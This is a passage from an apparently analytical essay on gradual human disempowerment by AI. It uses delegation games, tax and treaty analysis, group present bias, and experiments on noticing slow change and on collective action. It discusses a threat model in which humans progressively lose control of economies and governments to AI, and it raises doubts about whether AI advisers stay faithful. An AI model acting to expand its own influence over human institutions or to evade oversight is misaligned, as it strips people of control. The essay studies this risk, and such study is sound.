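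The result depends on what happens to the laid-off workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, each layoff would add to demand, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms would then automate too slowly. They think such moves are unlikely in the near term, because workers displaced in earlier waves suffered large and lasting falls in income.

Falling demand hurts a firm's owners, but a decline in ordinary people's influence over government might not. Owners who expect to prosper in an economy run by AI have no reason to regret delegating to AI. In that case, the firms have a conflict of interest with everybody else rather than a collective action problem, and an agreement among themselves would not resolve it.

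Individual users can face the same kind of problem. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) looks at people deciding whether to check what an AI system tells them. Checking takes the user's time, but much of the benefit goes to others who later rely on the work. The paper treats this partly as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for games like the one above, and partly as a coordination problem.

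*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares well-known failures of cooperation, points out that defecting is not always a dominant strategy. In a bank run, for example, customers withdraw their money because they expect others to, and would otherwise leave it there. Whether a party would defect regardless of what others do, or only because it expects them to defect, matters most between states. Two states that hand military decisions to AI only out of fear of each other can be in a similar position to the bank's customers, and inspections that reassure both might then be enough to stop them.

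### What a binding rule changes

If a law stops all ten firms from delegating, each ends at 0 instead of −2. All ten would vote for it, including any that would delegate without it. This is consistent, because the law would stop every firm from delegating, which no firm can do by holding back on its own.

A charge can also work. Each delegation does 4.5 of harm to the other nine firms, so a charge of 4.5 makes the delegating firm face the full cost of 5. A firm that would gain 3 then holds back, but one that would gain 6 still delegates, as it should, because its gain exceeds the harm, whereas a ban would stop both. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour such a tax on each automated task. They find that a tax on profits would not change firms' choices, since it takes the same share whatever a firm decides. A 50 per cent profits tax would reduce the advantage of delegating from 2.5 to 1.25, and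 firms would still delegate. But a tax on automation requires officials to measure how much each firm has automated, which is harder than reading its profits from its accounts.

The next table shows what happens if some firms stay outside the rule and delegate.

| Firms outside the rule | Result for each outsider | Result for each firm under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
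| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | −2 | n/a |

The rule can be useful even if not every firm joins. With one firm outside it, the nine firms under it end at −0.5, which is much better than −2, and they benefit as long as fewer than four firms stay out. In the fuller model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, an agreement among nine of ten firms would eliminate eight-ninths of those nine firms' excess automation.

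An outsider always does better than a member by 3, so every firm would prefer to be an outsider. A firm that left a ten-member agreement would go from 0 to 2.5, because the other nine would still be better off continuing without it. An agreement of exactly seven is more stable. If one firm left, the remaining six would end at −2 and have no reason to continue. If they gave up, the firm that left would also end at −2, instead of the −1.5 it had as a member, so it has a reason to stay. Smaller agreements can hold together because losing any one member could end them, but they leave more harm in place.

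For countries, the results may also accumulate. An outsider that gains 3 more than its neighbours every year will be 30 ahead after ten years and can use that wealth to put pressure on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps that depend on international coordination.

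But this assumes that the harm crosses borders. If four-fifths of the harm fell on the country that delegated, it would lose 4 at home for a gain of 3, and a government that cared about its citizens would hold back without any treaty. Some of the possible losses, such as people's control over their own courts and ministries, are mostly domestic. Other countries' choices affect a country's restraint most in military and economic competition.

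Firms that deal with one another for years can also enforce an agreement themselves. Suppose the game's gains and losses recur every year, and the ten firms agree to hold back until one cheats, after which all will delegate forever. A firm that cheats gets 2.5 this year and −2 in every later year. With steady discounting, cheating leaves a firm worse off if its yearly discount factor is above about 0.56, and most firms are more patient than that. Present bias makes the agreement more fragile. With a discount factor of 0.6, the threat of permanent delegation deters an unbiased firm but not one that gives all future years only 80 per cent of their normal weight.

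Such an agreement also fails if cheating stays secret for long enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm that could hide its delegation for six years would gain by cheating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that such agreements would survive, partly because rivals can't see how far a firm has automated and partly because automation is expensive to reverse. Public measures of delegation would therefore be useful even to firms that already understand the danger, since they need to detect cheating before they can punish it.

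### How competition could raise the stakes

Kulveit and colleagues describe several economic pressures that would change the numbers in this game, the main one being competition. They expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supply chains, so companies that insist on close human oversight will fall behind and may fail. This is harsher than the game, where a firm that holds back suffers but survives. If the cautious firms go bankrupt, the managers who would have supported a rule lose their say in the industry.

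In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, better AI makes the problem of excess automation worse. If AI raises a firm's output as well as reducing its costs, the firm also expects automation to win customers from its rivals. Because every firm reasons this way, they all automate even more, but their market shares stay the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that this result is about excess automation rather than overall welfare, since prices fall as output rises and customers may still benefit.

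Another pressure is anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it, even if AI can't yet do it well enough. Suppose students avoid radiology because they expect AI to read scans in ten years. Hospitals then run short of radiologists and buy the AI sooner, so the forecast comes true partly because people believed it. No single student could have prevented this by training as a radiologist.

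Disinvestment can also make a rule no longer worthwhile. Moving all ten firms from −2 back to 0 is worth 2 to each. But suppose their experienced staff have left, and rebuilding a department that can work without AI would cost each firm 3. All ten would then vote against a rule they would have supported a few years earlier, and given their current position, they would be right to. Firms can become locked in this way without an adversary or a broken promise.

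Part of the gain from delegating comes from what Kulveit and colleagues call governance gaps. Firms that employ people must comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while firms that use AI face few equivalent costs. If avoiding these costs accounts for 1 of the 3 that a firm gains, equal treatment would reduce its gain to 2. Delegating would still leave the firm 1.5 ahead, so closing the gap would slow delegation in marginal cases without ending the problem. Kulveit and colleagues' point about relative costs doesn't depend on their claim that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum", which is overstated because laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety already apply to many of its uses.

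Companies also have reasons to keep people in charge, such as legal liability, customers who want to deal with a person, and mistakes by the AI. If these reduced the gain from delegating below 0.5, each firm would choose on its own not to delegate.

### Economic power, politics and culture

A binding government rule would solve the firms' problem, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments and public opinion will stay independent enough to provide one. Companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to spend some of that profit on politics and advertising, and when this spending succeeds, they profit more. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence legislation and public attitudes.

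The ten firms would benefit from a ban, so the game needs another party to show how this could work. Suppose an AI company charges each firm 1 to delegate, and the firm's gain of 3 is what remains after that charge. The AI company earns 10 if everyone delegates and nothing under a ban, so it would spend up to 10 to prevent one. The ban is worth 20 to the ten firms together, but each gets the same benefit whether or not it pays for the campaign, so each has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. If the firms can't organise, the AI company can outspend them even though they have more at stake together.

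The feedbacks that Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken several of the ways people coordinate. Strikes and protests lose much of their force once employers and governments can do without people's labour. Voters can demand a rule only if they share some understanding of what is happening, and AI may increasingly shape the news and conversation that inform them. Agreeing to stop delegating to AI could therefore become harder the longer the delegation continues.

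Using one institution to make up for another's failure can shift the problem instead of solving it. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and support everyone from the proceeds, but citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on their work or taxes. A government with the power to protect culture from manipulation by AI would also have more power over what its citizens read and believe. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution makes people rely more on the state just as the state is coming under the same pressure to automate, though they don't conclude that redistribution is a mistake.

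This part of their argument shows that one institution can make another worse, but not that it will. They say that the economy, culture and the state influence each other regardless of human values, so this influence can also work in people's favour. A hostile public can frighten politicians into regulating, and regulation can reduce the profits that pay for lobbying. Which feedback is stronger probably depends on how early the opposition forms.

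### Groups that are less patient than their members

A government that takes the matter up still has to decide as a group, and a group can show present bias even if none of its members do.

Take a committee of two members who both discount steadily. One has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. They decide by adding up their valuations, which comes to the same thing as averaging their weights:

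| Years from now | Impatient member | Patient member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 |

The committee chooses a benefit of 10 now over 13.5 next year, because 13.5 × 0.7 is only 9.45. If both dates are two years later, it prefers the 13.5, because 10 × 0.53 is 5.3 and 13.5 × 0.427 is about 5.8. After two years the 10 is available immediately, and the committee switches to it even though neither member's preference has changed, since the impatient one wanted the 10 all along and the patient one the 13.5.

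The reversal happens because the impatient member hardly cares about distant years and so has little effect on choices about them. The group therefore follows the patient member's preference when planning for the far future, but the impatient member's when deciding what to do now.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) show in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that when members with the same tastes but different discount factors add up their valuations, with any fixed weights, the group is present-biased. More broadly, they prove that if a rule ranks all the options on a single scale, respects unanimous preferences, and gives the same ranking however far off the options are, it must follow only one member's discount factor.

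Majority voting doesn't avoid the difficulty. One of Jackson and Yariv's examples has three voters with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and with figures filled in it could describe three budgets:

| Budget | Benefits in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first voter | Value to the second voter | Value to the third voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
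| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Two of the three voters prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. Whatever the group adopts, a majority would rather have something else, and the order of the votes may decide the outcome. Quinn's self-torturer had preferences that ran in a loop like this, but here no single voter's preferences do.

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, had people choose on behalf of others who had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these "planners" showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. Nobody had to wait for anything. In the design described in the 2011 paper, tokens of different colours stood for different dates, and each recipient exchanged them for cash at rates that matched an assigned discount factor. This kept the recipients' own impatience out of the results,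 but the arithmetic alone would make a planner who maximised total payoffs look present-biased. The experiment shows that people often combine others' interests in roughly this way, but it doesn't show how a real committee bargains.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that a group can be consistent if its members' weights change over time. In the two-member committee, the impatient member's weight would have to fall from 50 per cent to about 36 per cent after one year and 24 per cent after two. Millner and Heal give the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and get equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly. If a planner again gave the twins equal weight ten years later, the planner would want to move money from Bertha to Ada, even though everything that had happened was foreseeable. Holding Ada to the original division seems fairer, and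 it amounts to giving her less weight as time passes.

That works for a fixed group that can remember what it agreed. Millner and Heal accept that constant weights are more realistic where one group of people replaces another, as generations do. A legislature is closer to this second case, because its newly elected members expect a full vote, even if impatient members before them had already used up part of it. If so, a parliament of patient and impatient people could vote for strict limits on AI two years in advance and then postpone them as the date approached, without any member being weak-willed. From outside, this would look the same as one minister procrastinating. Teaching these legislators about their own present bias would not help, because they have none, but a law that took effect automatically still could.

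### Whether loyal AI advisers would solve the problem

AI might also make coordination easier. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with competition.

The optimistic case starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining took little money or effort, a polluter and its neighbours could reach a deal that suited them all better than either unlimited pollution or none. Usually the neighbours are too numerous to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, a member of Google DeepMind's policy staff writing in a personal capacity, expects personal AI agents to remove most of these obstacles. If a factory wanted to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price. *The Coasean Singularity*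 also predicts that AI agents will dramatically lower transaction costs. Researchers have begun to study how such agents behave, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether self-interested agents cooperate when they can write their own contracts.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that the cost of negotiating is not the main obstacle. The firms in their model would over-automate even if negotiating were free, because each would gain by breaking the agreement. Negotiations between workers' agents and the workers' own employer would not be enough either, since much of the harm from a layoff falls on other firms, which take no part in those talks.

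The delegation game suggests that both sides are partly right. Krier proposes automated escrow, in which each party deposits money that it would lose by cheating. In the game, a deposit of slightly more than 2.5 would deter a firm from breaking its promise, provided someone could verify whether it had delegated. Technology could therefore make agreements easier to enforce.

It is less clear that technology would persuade everyone to join. If nine firms have signed and the tenth hasn't, the tenth gains 2.5 by delegating and the others lose 4.5 in total. They could pay it 3 to sign, and all ten would be better off. But then every firm has a reason to wait, so that it can be paid to sign last. The firms could instead write a contract that takes effect only if all ten sign, so that any firm that refuses loses 2. After a refusal, however, the other nine would still prefer a nine-firm agreement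 to none. A clever adviser would expect them to give in, and would advise its client to refuse. Krier suggests charging people who hold out for extreme prices, but someone would need authority over them to collect the charge.

This is close to the centre of a disagreement between Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and the paper's authors. Greenblatt understands them to claim that people would lose their influence even if everyone had a loyal AI representing them and managing their assets, and he disagrees. One author confirmed that this was their view, in the sense that such AIs wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour, but was not certain of it. This author thinks the disagreement depends mainly on whether these problems get easier or harder as everybody becomes smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant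 AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a way out, but they might also race to make binding threats or refuse to share power for fear of losing it later.

Greenblatt's position is strongest if people start with enough wealth and power for their advisers to use. People need something to offer in a bargain, and most have mainly their labour. The same author imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city, with some human advocates. The advocates are sincere, but the city's economy grows much faster than anything they can earn for the monkeys, who eventually can't afford to keep the forest. The comparison assumes that property rights and votes won't protect people who have stopped being productive. Krier's proposal addresses part of this by having agents settle some community questions with equal votes, whatever each person can pay. Krier also acknowledges that people with political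 power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later, and making bargaining easier does little about that.

Loyal AI advisers would also have to leave their clients with some real control. A person who accepts every deal an adviser recommends because the negotiations are too fast and complicated to follow has delegated those decisions too. That may be acceptable if the adviser is faithful and the person can replace it, but it is more worrying if the person can no longer tell whether the adviser is faithful.

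The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to collude against people. Some critics think it does, and object that systems with different owners would compete, but in the delegation game competition causes the problem. The argument does require that delegating benefits each party even if the rest hold back, that most of the harm falls on others, and that no authority is both able and willing to bind enough of the parties. It also requires that better AI strengthens these pressures more than it improves people's ability to make and enforce agreements.

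Other critics question Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that present institutions serve people fairly well and can still correct their mistakes. If those institutions were already failing before AI, people may be less able to coordinate than this assumption implies, and have less time to do it. The danger would then be more urgent, but it would also be harder to tell how much of any later loss of influence was due to AI.

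## Evidence on whether people notice gradual change

The ten firms in the delegation game knew exactly how much they lost with each handover. Real people might not notice that they are losing anything, in which case they would see no reason to ask for a binding rule or to train staff who can work without AI. Most research on whether people notice slow change concerns the weather or simple judgements in a laboratory. Experiments with AI systems are more relevant, but they mostly test sudden changes over short sessions.

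### One trend shown as temperatures or as frozen lakes

People in Princeton, New Jersey, used to skate on the local lake, but it had not frozen over for several years when Grace Liu, then an undergraduate there, looked into it. In Springer Nature Communities' *Informing the Boiling Frog*, her research group recalls that residents felt this as a loss, though they might not have noticed slightly milder winters.

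Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested this observation in an experiment with 799 people in the United States. Everyone read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters where people skate on the lake. Some then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated 18 pairs of graphs in which temperature and freezing had equally strong correlations with time, so neither graph in a pair showed a clearer trend.

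People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, against 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. The effect size was 0.40, which means a random viewer of the lake graph would give a higher rating than a random viewer of the temperature graph about 61 per cent of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more than the temperature group did, even though only the temperature group had seen the temperatures. The difference remained when the researchers used records from five real lakes, and when they added a trend line to the temperature graph to make the direction obvious.

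A follow-up study asked 398 people whether the data contained a point that departed sharply from the usual pattern. There was no such point, because every graph was built with a constant rate of change. Even so, 73 per cent of the lake group said they saw one, compared with 56 per cent of the temperature group, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. People who saw a jump also rated the impact of climate change higher, but they weren't randomly assigned to see one, so people who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see a jump.

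Liu and colleagues explain the illusion with a statistical model. For each year i, it calculates how well the data fit the idea that one rate of freezing applied up to that year and another applied afterwards:

P(change at i | data) ∝ P(data up to i | first rate) × P(data after i | second rate)

For temperatures, the model uses two averages instead of two rates and allows for ordinary variation between winters. That variation accounts for much of a slow trend, because a few mild winters could be chance. A lake record has only two values, frozen or not frozen, and no such spread, so a shift from freezing often to freezing seldom looks like a change in the rate. The model gave more precise dates for the lake data than for the temperatures. The temperature dates also became more precise when the researchers set the assumed variation far below its real level.

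So the illusion doesn't depend on careless thinking. But the model has exactly one jump built in and leaves out the possibility of a steady trend, so it explains why people agree on a date better than why they believe in a jump at all. Emotion may also play a part, since losing a skating season is sadder than seeing a line rise on a graph. Relabelling the same yes-or-no data with the plainer "above 29°F" and "below 29°F" weakened the effect for unclear trends but made little difference for clear ones.

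This is only modest evidence that people fail to notice gradual change. The temperature group gave an average rating of 6.6 out of 10, and in another experiment people who saw temperatures gave higher ratings than people who saw no data. Participants could see a gradual trend when eighty years of it appeared in one picture, but people have no such picture in daily life. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which many Floridians could not detect temperature increases over five years. Their sense of risk depended more on their beliefs and politics than on how much their area had warmed.

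### What people come to regard as normal

To notice a slow change, people have to compare the present with what they remember. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) estimated how far back that comparison reaches. The study counted the posts about weather in each county and week, among 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. People post more about weather that is unusual for the place and season. Some counties had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, so the study could compare places where an unusual temperature was new with places where it had recurred for years.

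People stopped commenting more than usual on unusually cold weather once their county had experienced it for about five years in a row. This is consistent with people forming their baseline from the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. They seemed to get used to hot, humid weather even faster, though those estimates were less precise. A baseline can therefore shift well within one person's memory. Ecologists had often described shifting baselines as a change between generations, in which younger people never see what older people remember.

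People might stop commenting on the weather because they have adapted, for instance by buying warmer clothes, so that the cold no longer bothers them. Or they might have normalised it, so that the cold bothers them as much as before but no longer surprises them. Counting posts about the weather can't distinguish these explanations, because both would reduce the number. Moore and colleagues therefore measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, which extreme temperatures make more negative. If people had adapted, their mood should have recovered as the comments died away. It was still worse after five to ten years of exposure, so they had normalised the temperatures without adapting to them.

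The posts show what people think is worth mentioning, and people can stop mentioning something while still being aware of it. Twitter users are also not typical of the population. Moore and colleagues point out that storms, floods and wildfires may stay noticeable even when average temperatures don't.

A moving baseline could obscure how much delegation to AI has grown overall. Suppose AI's share of a government's decisions rises by 3 percentage points a year, and people compare the present with five years ago. They will always see a change of 15 points, whether the share has reached 20 per cent or 80. Moore and colleagues found something similar when they applied their baseline to climate projections with high emissions. The weather would seem colder than normal in about a quarter of years this century, despite continued warming.

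But a moving baseline only hides change that is slow compared with memory. If AI's share of decisions rose by 10 percentage points a year, the gap between the present and a five-year-old baseline would be 50 points, and few people would miss it. AI may be spreading fast enough for people to notice in some occupations, although people also tend to underestimate compounding growth. Nobody has measured how quickly baselines move for AI, and there is no particular reason to expect the same two to eight years.

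*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study of problem-solving with AI that questioned participants in three waves, reports a small sign of normalisation. Average concern about data safety fell from 5.9 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale. The paper suggests that participants may have come to trust the systems' security, or that privacy may have become less salient to them. Telling these explanations apart would take a separate measure of harm, such as how often the systems leaked users' data.

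A loss of influence to AI would be harder to study this way. Cold weather is unpleasant even when people expect it, but handing decisions to a capable AI system may be pleasant from the start, so researchers might not detect a worse mood. They would have to measure influence itself, for example by recording how often an appeal to a human official changes the outcome.

### When examples become rarer or more common

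Other research suggests that people can overreact to a problem that is going away. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they had previously called not blue. The same thing happened when participants judged faces for threat as threatening faces became rare, and when they decided which research proposals to allow as unethical ones became rare. With the dots, neither warning people in advance nor paying them to be consistent removed the effect.

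If this carries over to AI, a society that reduced serious AI failures might become stricter about minor ones instead of overlooking them, and never feel that the problem had shrunk.

In one of their seven studies, Levari and colleagues increased the number of blue dots, and participants became less likely to call a given dot blue. Gradual disempowerment would similarly make losses of human control more common, so people surrounded by automated decisions might be slower to count a borderline case as one. And as human decisions became rare, people might begin to count an official clicking "approve" on whatever the AI recommends as one. These are large extrapolations from coloured dots. The effect also isn't specific to slow change, since participants' judgments shifted similarly whether blue dots became rare gradually or abruptly.

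It is uncertain how general the effect is. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology papers, repeated a version about women's body size with 201 participants and found no significant effect. It attributed this mainly to the original design, which showed too few of the ambiguous bodies on which people's judgement was likely to shift. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) notes that other researchers found the effect for women's bodies but not for men's, which suggests that social expectations matter. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Ammalainen and Eppinger) reports that some people, particularly older adults, don't show the effect. A replication of the original paper has been proposed on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*.

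### An experiment on gradual misconduct that did not hold up

One experiment compared a slow decline in standards with a sudden one. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 people photographs of jars that each held about $10 in pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of the amount, which participants had to approve or reject. For one group, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups judged identical estimates, people approved 52 per cent after the gradual rise and 24 per cent after the jump.

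Even taken at face value, the result did not prove that people had failed to notice. Approving a $14 estimate paid 56 cents, while the expected penalty for approving a bad one was 50 cents, based on a one-in-ten chance of a check and a $5 penalty. Someone who knew the estimate was false could reasonably have approved it anyway. Two later studies in the paper tried to rule this out.

The larger problem is that Max Bazerman, who wrote the paper with Francesca Gino, no longer stands by its claims. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint work, he wrote that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the results. He also reported that he had never had the raw data for any of the four studies. The paper is therefore not good evidence that small steps make misconduct easier to accept, though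 the failed replication doesn't show that people reliably notice small steps either.

### Experiments with AI systems

People can notice an AI system getting better or worse when they use it repeatedly and pay attention to its accuracy. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants worked with a system whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over several rounds. When asked how the accuracy had changed, they gave the rising system the highest ratings on average and the falling system the lowest. The difference between the rising and constant systems was much larger than the difference between the falling and constant ones, with effect sizes of about 1.4 and 0.5. A decline may therefore be harder to notice than an improvement.

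It also matters whether people find out when the AI was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the correct answers relied on a language model more or less depending on how reliable it was. But an unhelpful model still persuaded people who were unsure of their own answer 61 per cent of the time. In final rounds without feedback, models changed people's minds 89 per cent of the time when people had low initial confidence and 44 per cent when they had high confidence. Many real decisions also come without feedback. A loan officer who follows an AI's advice to refuse an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

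Sudden changes can also cause trouble. Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped at a known point. Players' performance fell sharply and recovered only partly over the next ten trials. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, switched people between a 2017 and a 2021 face-recognition model without telling them, and report that people had difficulty noticing. In *CRiDiT* (2026), which tested a system for tracking trust over 144 steps of interaction, users' trust hardly changed when the AI's quality declined. Steady trust can be reasonable in such cases. One participant trusted the AI less than its measured reliability justified both before and after the first decline, and so had no need to trust it less.

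If people often miss even a sudden change, they probably miss a slow one too, but that is an inference. A slow decline might be harder to spot because little changes from one day to the next, or easier to cope with because people have more time to adjust. An experiment could test this by lowering an AI adviser's accuracy from, say, 95 to 65 per cent, in one step for some people and over several weeks for others.

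In gradual disempowerment, AI gains influence partly by being good at its work, so accuracy is also not the main concern. The evidence on whether people notice AI's influence is mixed. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and people were often influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that tailored its advice to the participant's context changed more decisions, and participants reported feeling more influenced, though most ratings of the AI did not change. People may therefore have some awareness of an AI's influence, at least when asked about it straight afterwards. Neither result shows whether they would notice that influence growing over several years.

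### Yes-or-no indicators of delegation

Liu and colleagues recommend that policymakers and journalists use yes-or-no data to make climate trends easier to grasp. Governments and companies could publish similar yes-or-no indicators of delegation to AI, which would be more concrete than a percentage of automated tasks.

| Yes-or-no question | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|
| Did the tax office complete a week's work without its AI this year? | Managers may bring in extra staff for the test or choose a quiet week. |
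| Can a person who is refused a benefit reach an official with the power to reverse the decision? | The official may have the power but almost never use it. |
| Does the department have at least 50 people who can do the work unaided? | The number 50 is arbitrary, and their skills may be out of date. |
| Did staff overrule the AI in at least one case in a hundred? | A low rate may mean that staff have stopped checking, or that the AI is usually right. |

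A yes-or-no indicator can also make a steady trend look like a sudden event. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of AI code review, found that the approval rate followed a straight line. Suppose a company's reviewers approve 60 per cent of AI-written changes in the first year and 5 points more each year after that, and the company publishes only whether the rate is above 78 per cent. The answer is "no" for four years, which may reassure people while the rate is climbing. It becomes "yes" in the fifth year, and readers may look for a cause in that year. It then stays "yes", even if the reviewers end up approving nearly everything.

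The lake froze in some years and not in others, and people could see the "no" years becoming more frequent. A yearly test of whether an office can work without its AI would resemble the lake record more than a fixed cut-off would, especially if hundreds of offices took it. Liu and colleagues advise showing yes-or-no data beside the continuous data where possible, which would also let readers check whether a jump was real. They don't know whether the effect lasts when people see such graphs repeatedly.

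Their experiments also did not measure whether anyone acted. Participants spent about two minutes looking at a graph and rating a town, and had nothing to give up. A manager who learns that the department failed its test may still put off the training, or may decide that competitors leave no choice. If people agree beforehand on a limit for an indicator, it also gives them a definite place to stop, which Quinn's self-torturer lacked. But an agency that must keep 50 trained people may keep exactly 50 and let the other 400 go.

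## Experiments on groups facing delayed, gradual or uncertain harm

A clear measure of delegation does little good unless people act on it together. Economists and psychologists have studied this kind of collective action with games in which small groups spend real money to prevent a shared loss. The players know about the danger from the start, so a failure to notice it can't explain why a group fails. Most of the games represent climate change, and none involves AI.

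### Gradual damage and sudden catastrophe

In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 300 students in Magdeburg, Germany, buy poker chips that stood for cuts in emissions. There were three versions of the game, each played by ten groups of ten students. Each student had €11 to spend and could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten group members. Students also had €20 they couldn't spend, so nobody could end up owing money.

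With gradual damage, the game had no other rules. A cheap chip cost 10 cents and returned only 5 cents to its buyer, so a selfish player would buy none. But it returned 50 cents to the group, so the group did best if every player bought all ten of their cheap chips, for a total of 100. Each expensive chip also returned 50 cents to the group, but cost more than that.

The other two versions added a catastrophe that took €15 from each member unless the group bought enough chips. In one, everyone knew the threshold was 150. In the other, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after everyone had chosen, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. In all three versions, students first proposed a target for the group and pledged how much they would contribute, but neither was binding.

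| | Gradual damage | Threshold between 100 and 200 | Threshold known to be 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of chips for the group | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Each member's payoff at that number | €35 | €30 | €32.50 |
| Each member's payoff if nobody buys any | €31 | €16 | €16 |
| Average number the group pledged | 106 | 158 | 147 |
| Average number the group bought | 49 | 77 | 151 |
| Members who bought at least what they pledged | 33% | 18% | 98% |

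Eight of the ten groups avoided catastrophe when they knew the threshold. When they didn't know it, nine of the ten failed to avoid catastrophe. The remaining group had bought only 107 chips, which gave it a 7 per cent chance of success.

A known threshold makes this a coordination game. If the other nine members have bought 135 chips, the tenth needs to buy 15, and buying only 14 would save €1 but lose €15. So nobody gains by cheating if everyone else does their part. Buying nothing is also stable if nobody else buys, because one person can buy only 20 chips and can't reach 150 alone. But everyone prefers the safe outcome, and their pledges help them settle on it.

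If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Including the ordinary return, an expensive chip is worth 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the whole group, but it costs €1. Each member would therefore like the others to buy expensive chips, which makes this a collective action problem, like the game with gradual damage.

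The possibility of catastrophe made groups contribute more, 77 chips instead of 49. Barrett and Dannenberg take this to suggest that talk of "dangerous" climate change has probably helped a little. But 77 chips was only 39 per cent of the best contribution for a group facing catastrophe, while 49 was about half of the best for a group facing gradual damage. Falling short also cost much more when catastrophe was possible. Groups facing gradual damage got about half of the €4 per person they could have gained by cooperating. Members of a group that contributed 77 chips and suffered the catastrophe ended up with at most €19 each on average, when they could have had €30.

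Most players facing either gradual damage or an uncertain threshold bought no chips or exactly ten, which was the number of cheap chips available. Only a quarter of those with an uncertain threshold bought any expensive chips, and 2 in 100 bought all of them. If a loss of human control works like either of these games, we would expect many organisations to adopt inexpensive safeguards, such as a policy document or a yearly review, and few to pay for a department that can work without AI.

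When asked after the game, 59 per cent of students with an uncertain threshold were satisfied only a little or not at all with the outcome, but 72 per cent had little or no wish that they had contributed differently. These players mostly disliked what the group had done but thought their own part was reasonable, as we would expect in a collective action problem. Procrastinators would be more likely to regret their own choices.

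In this experiment, "gradual" means only that the damage gets a little worse with each missing chip. The players played once for money, after five practice rounds, and learned the result immediately. The experiment shows how much people will contribute to prevent damage that has no threshold, but not how they would respond to the same damage spread over decades.

### How much uncertainty a group can cope with

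In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation break down. They used the same chips and prices, with 500 students and five threshold ranges centred on 150.

Their model predicts a sharp dividing line. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/R, which is worth 15/R euros. Buying it is in the player's own interest, provided that the others do their part, if

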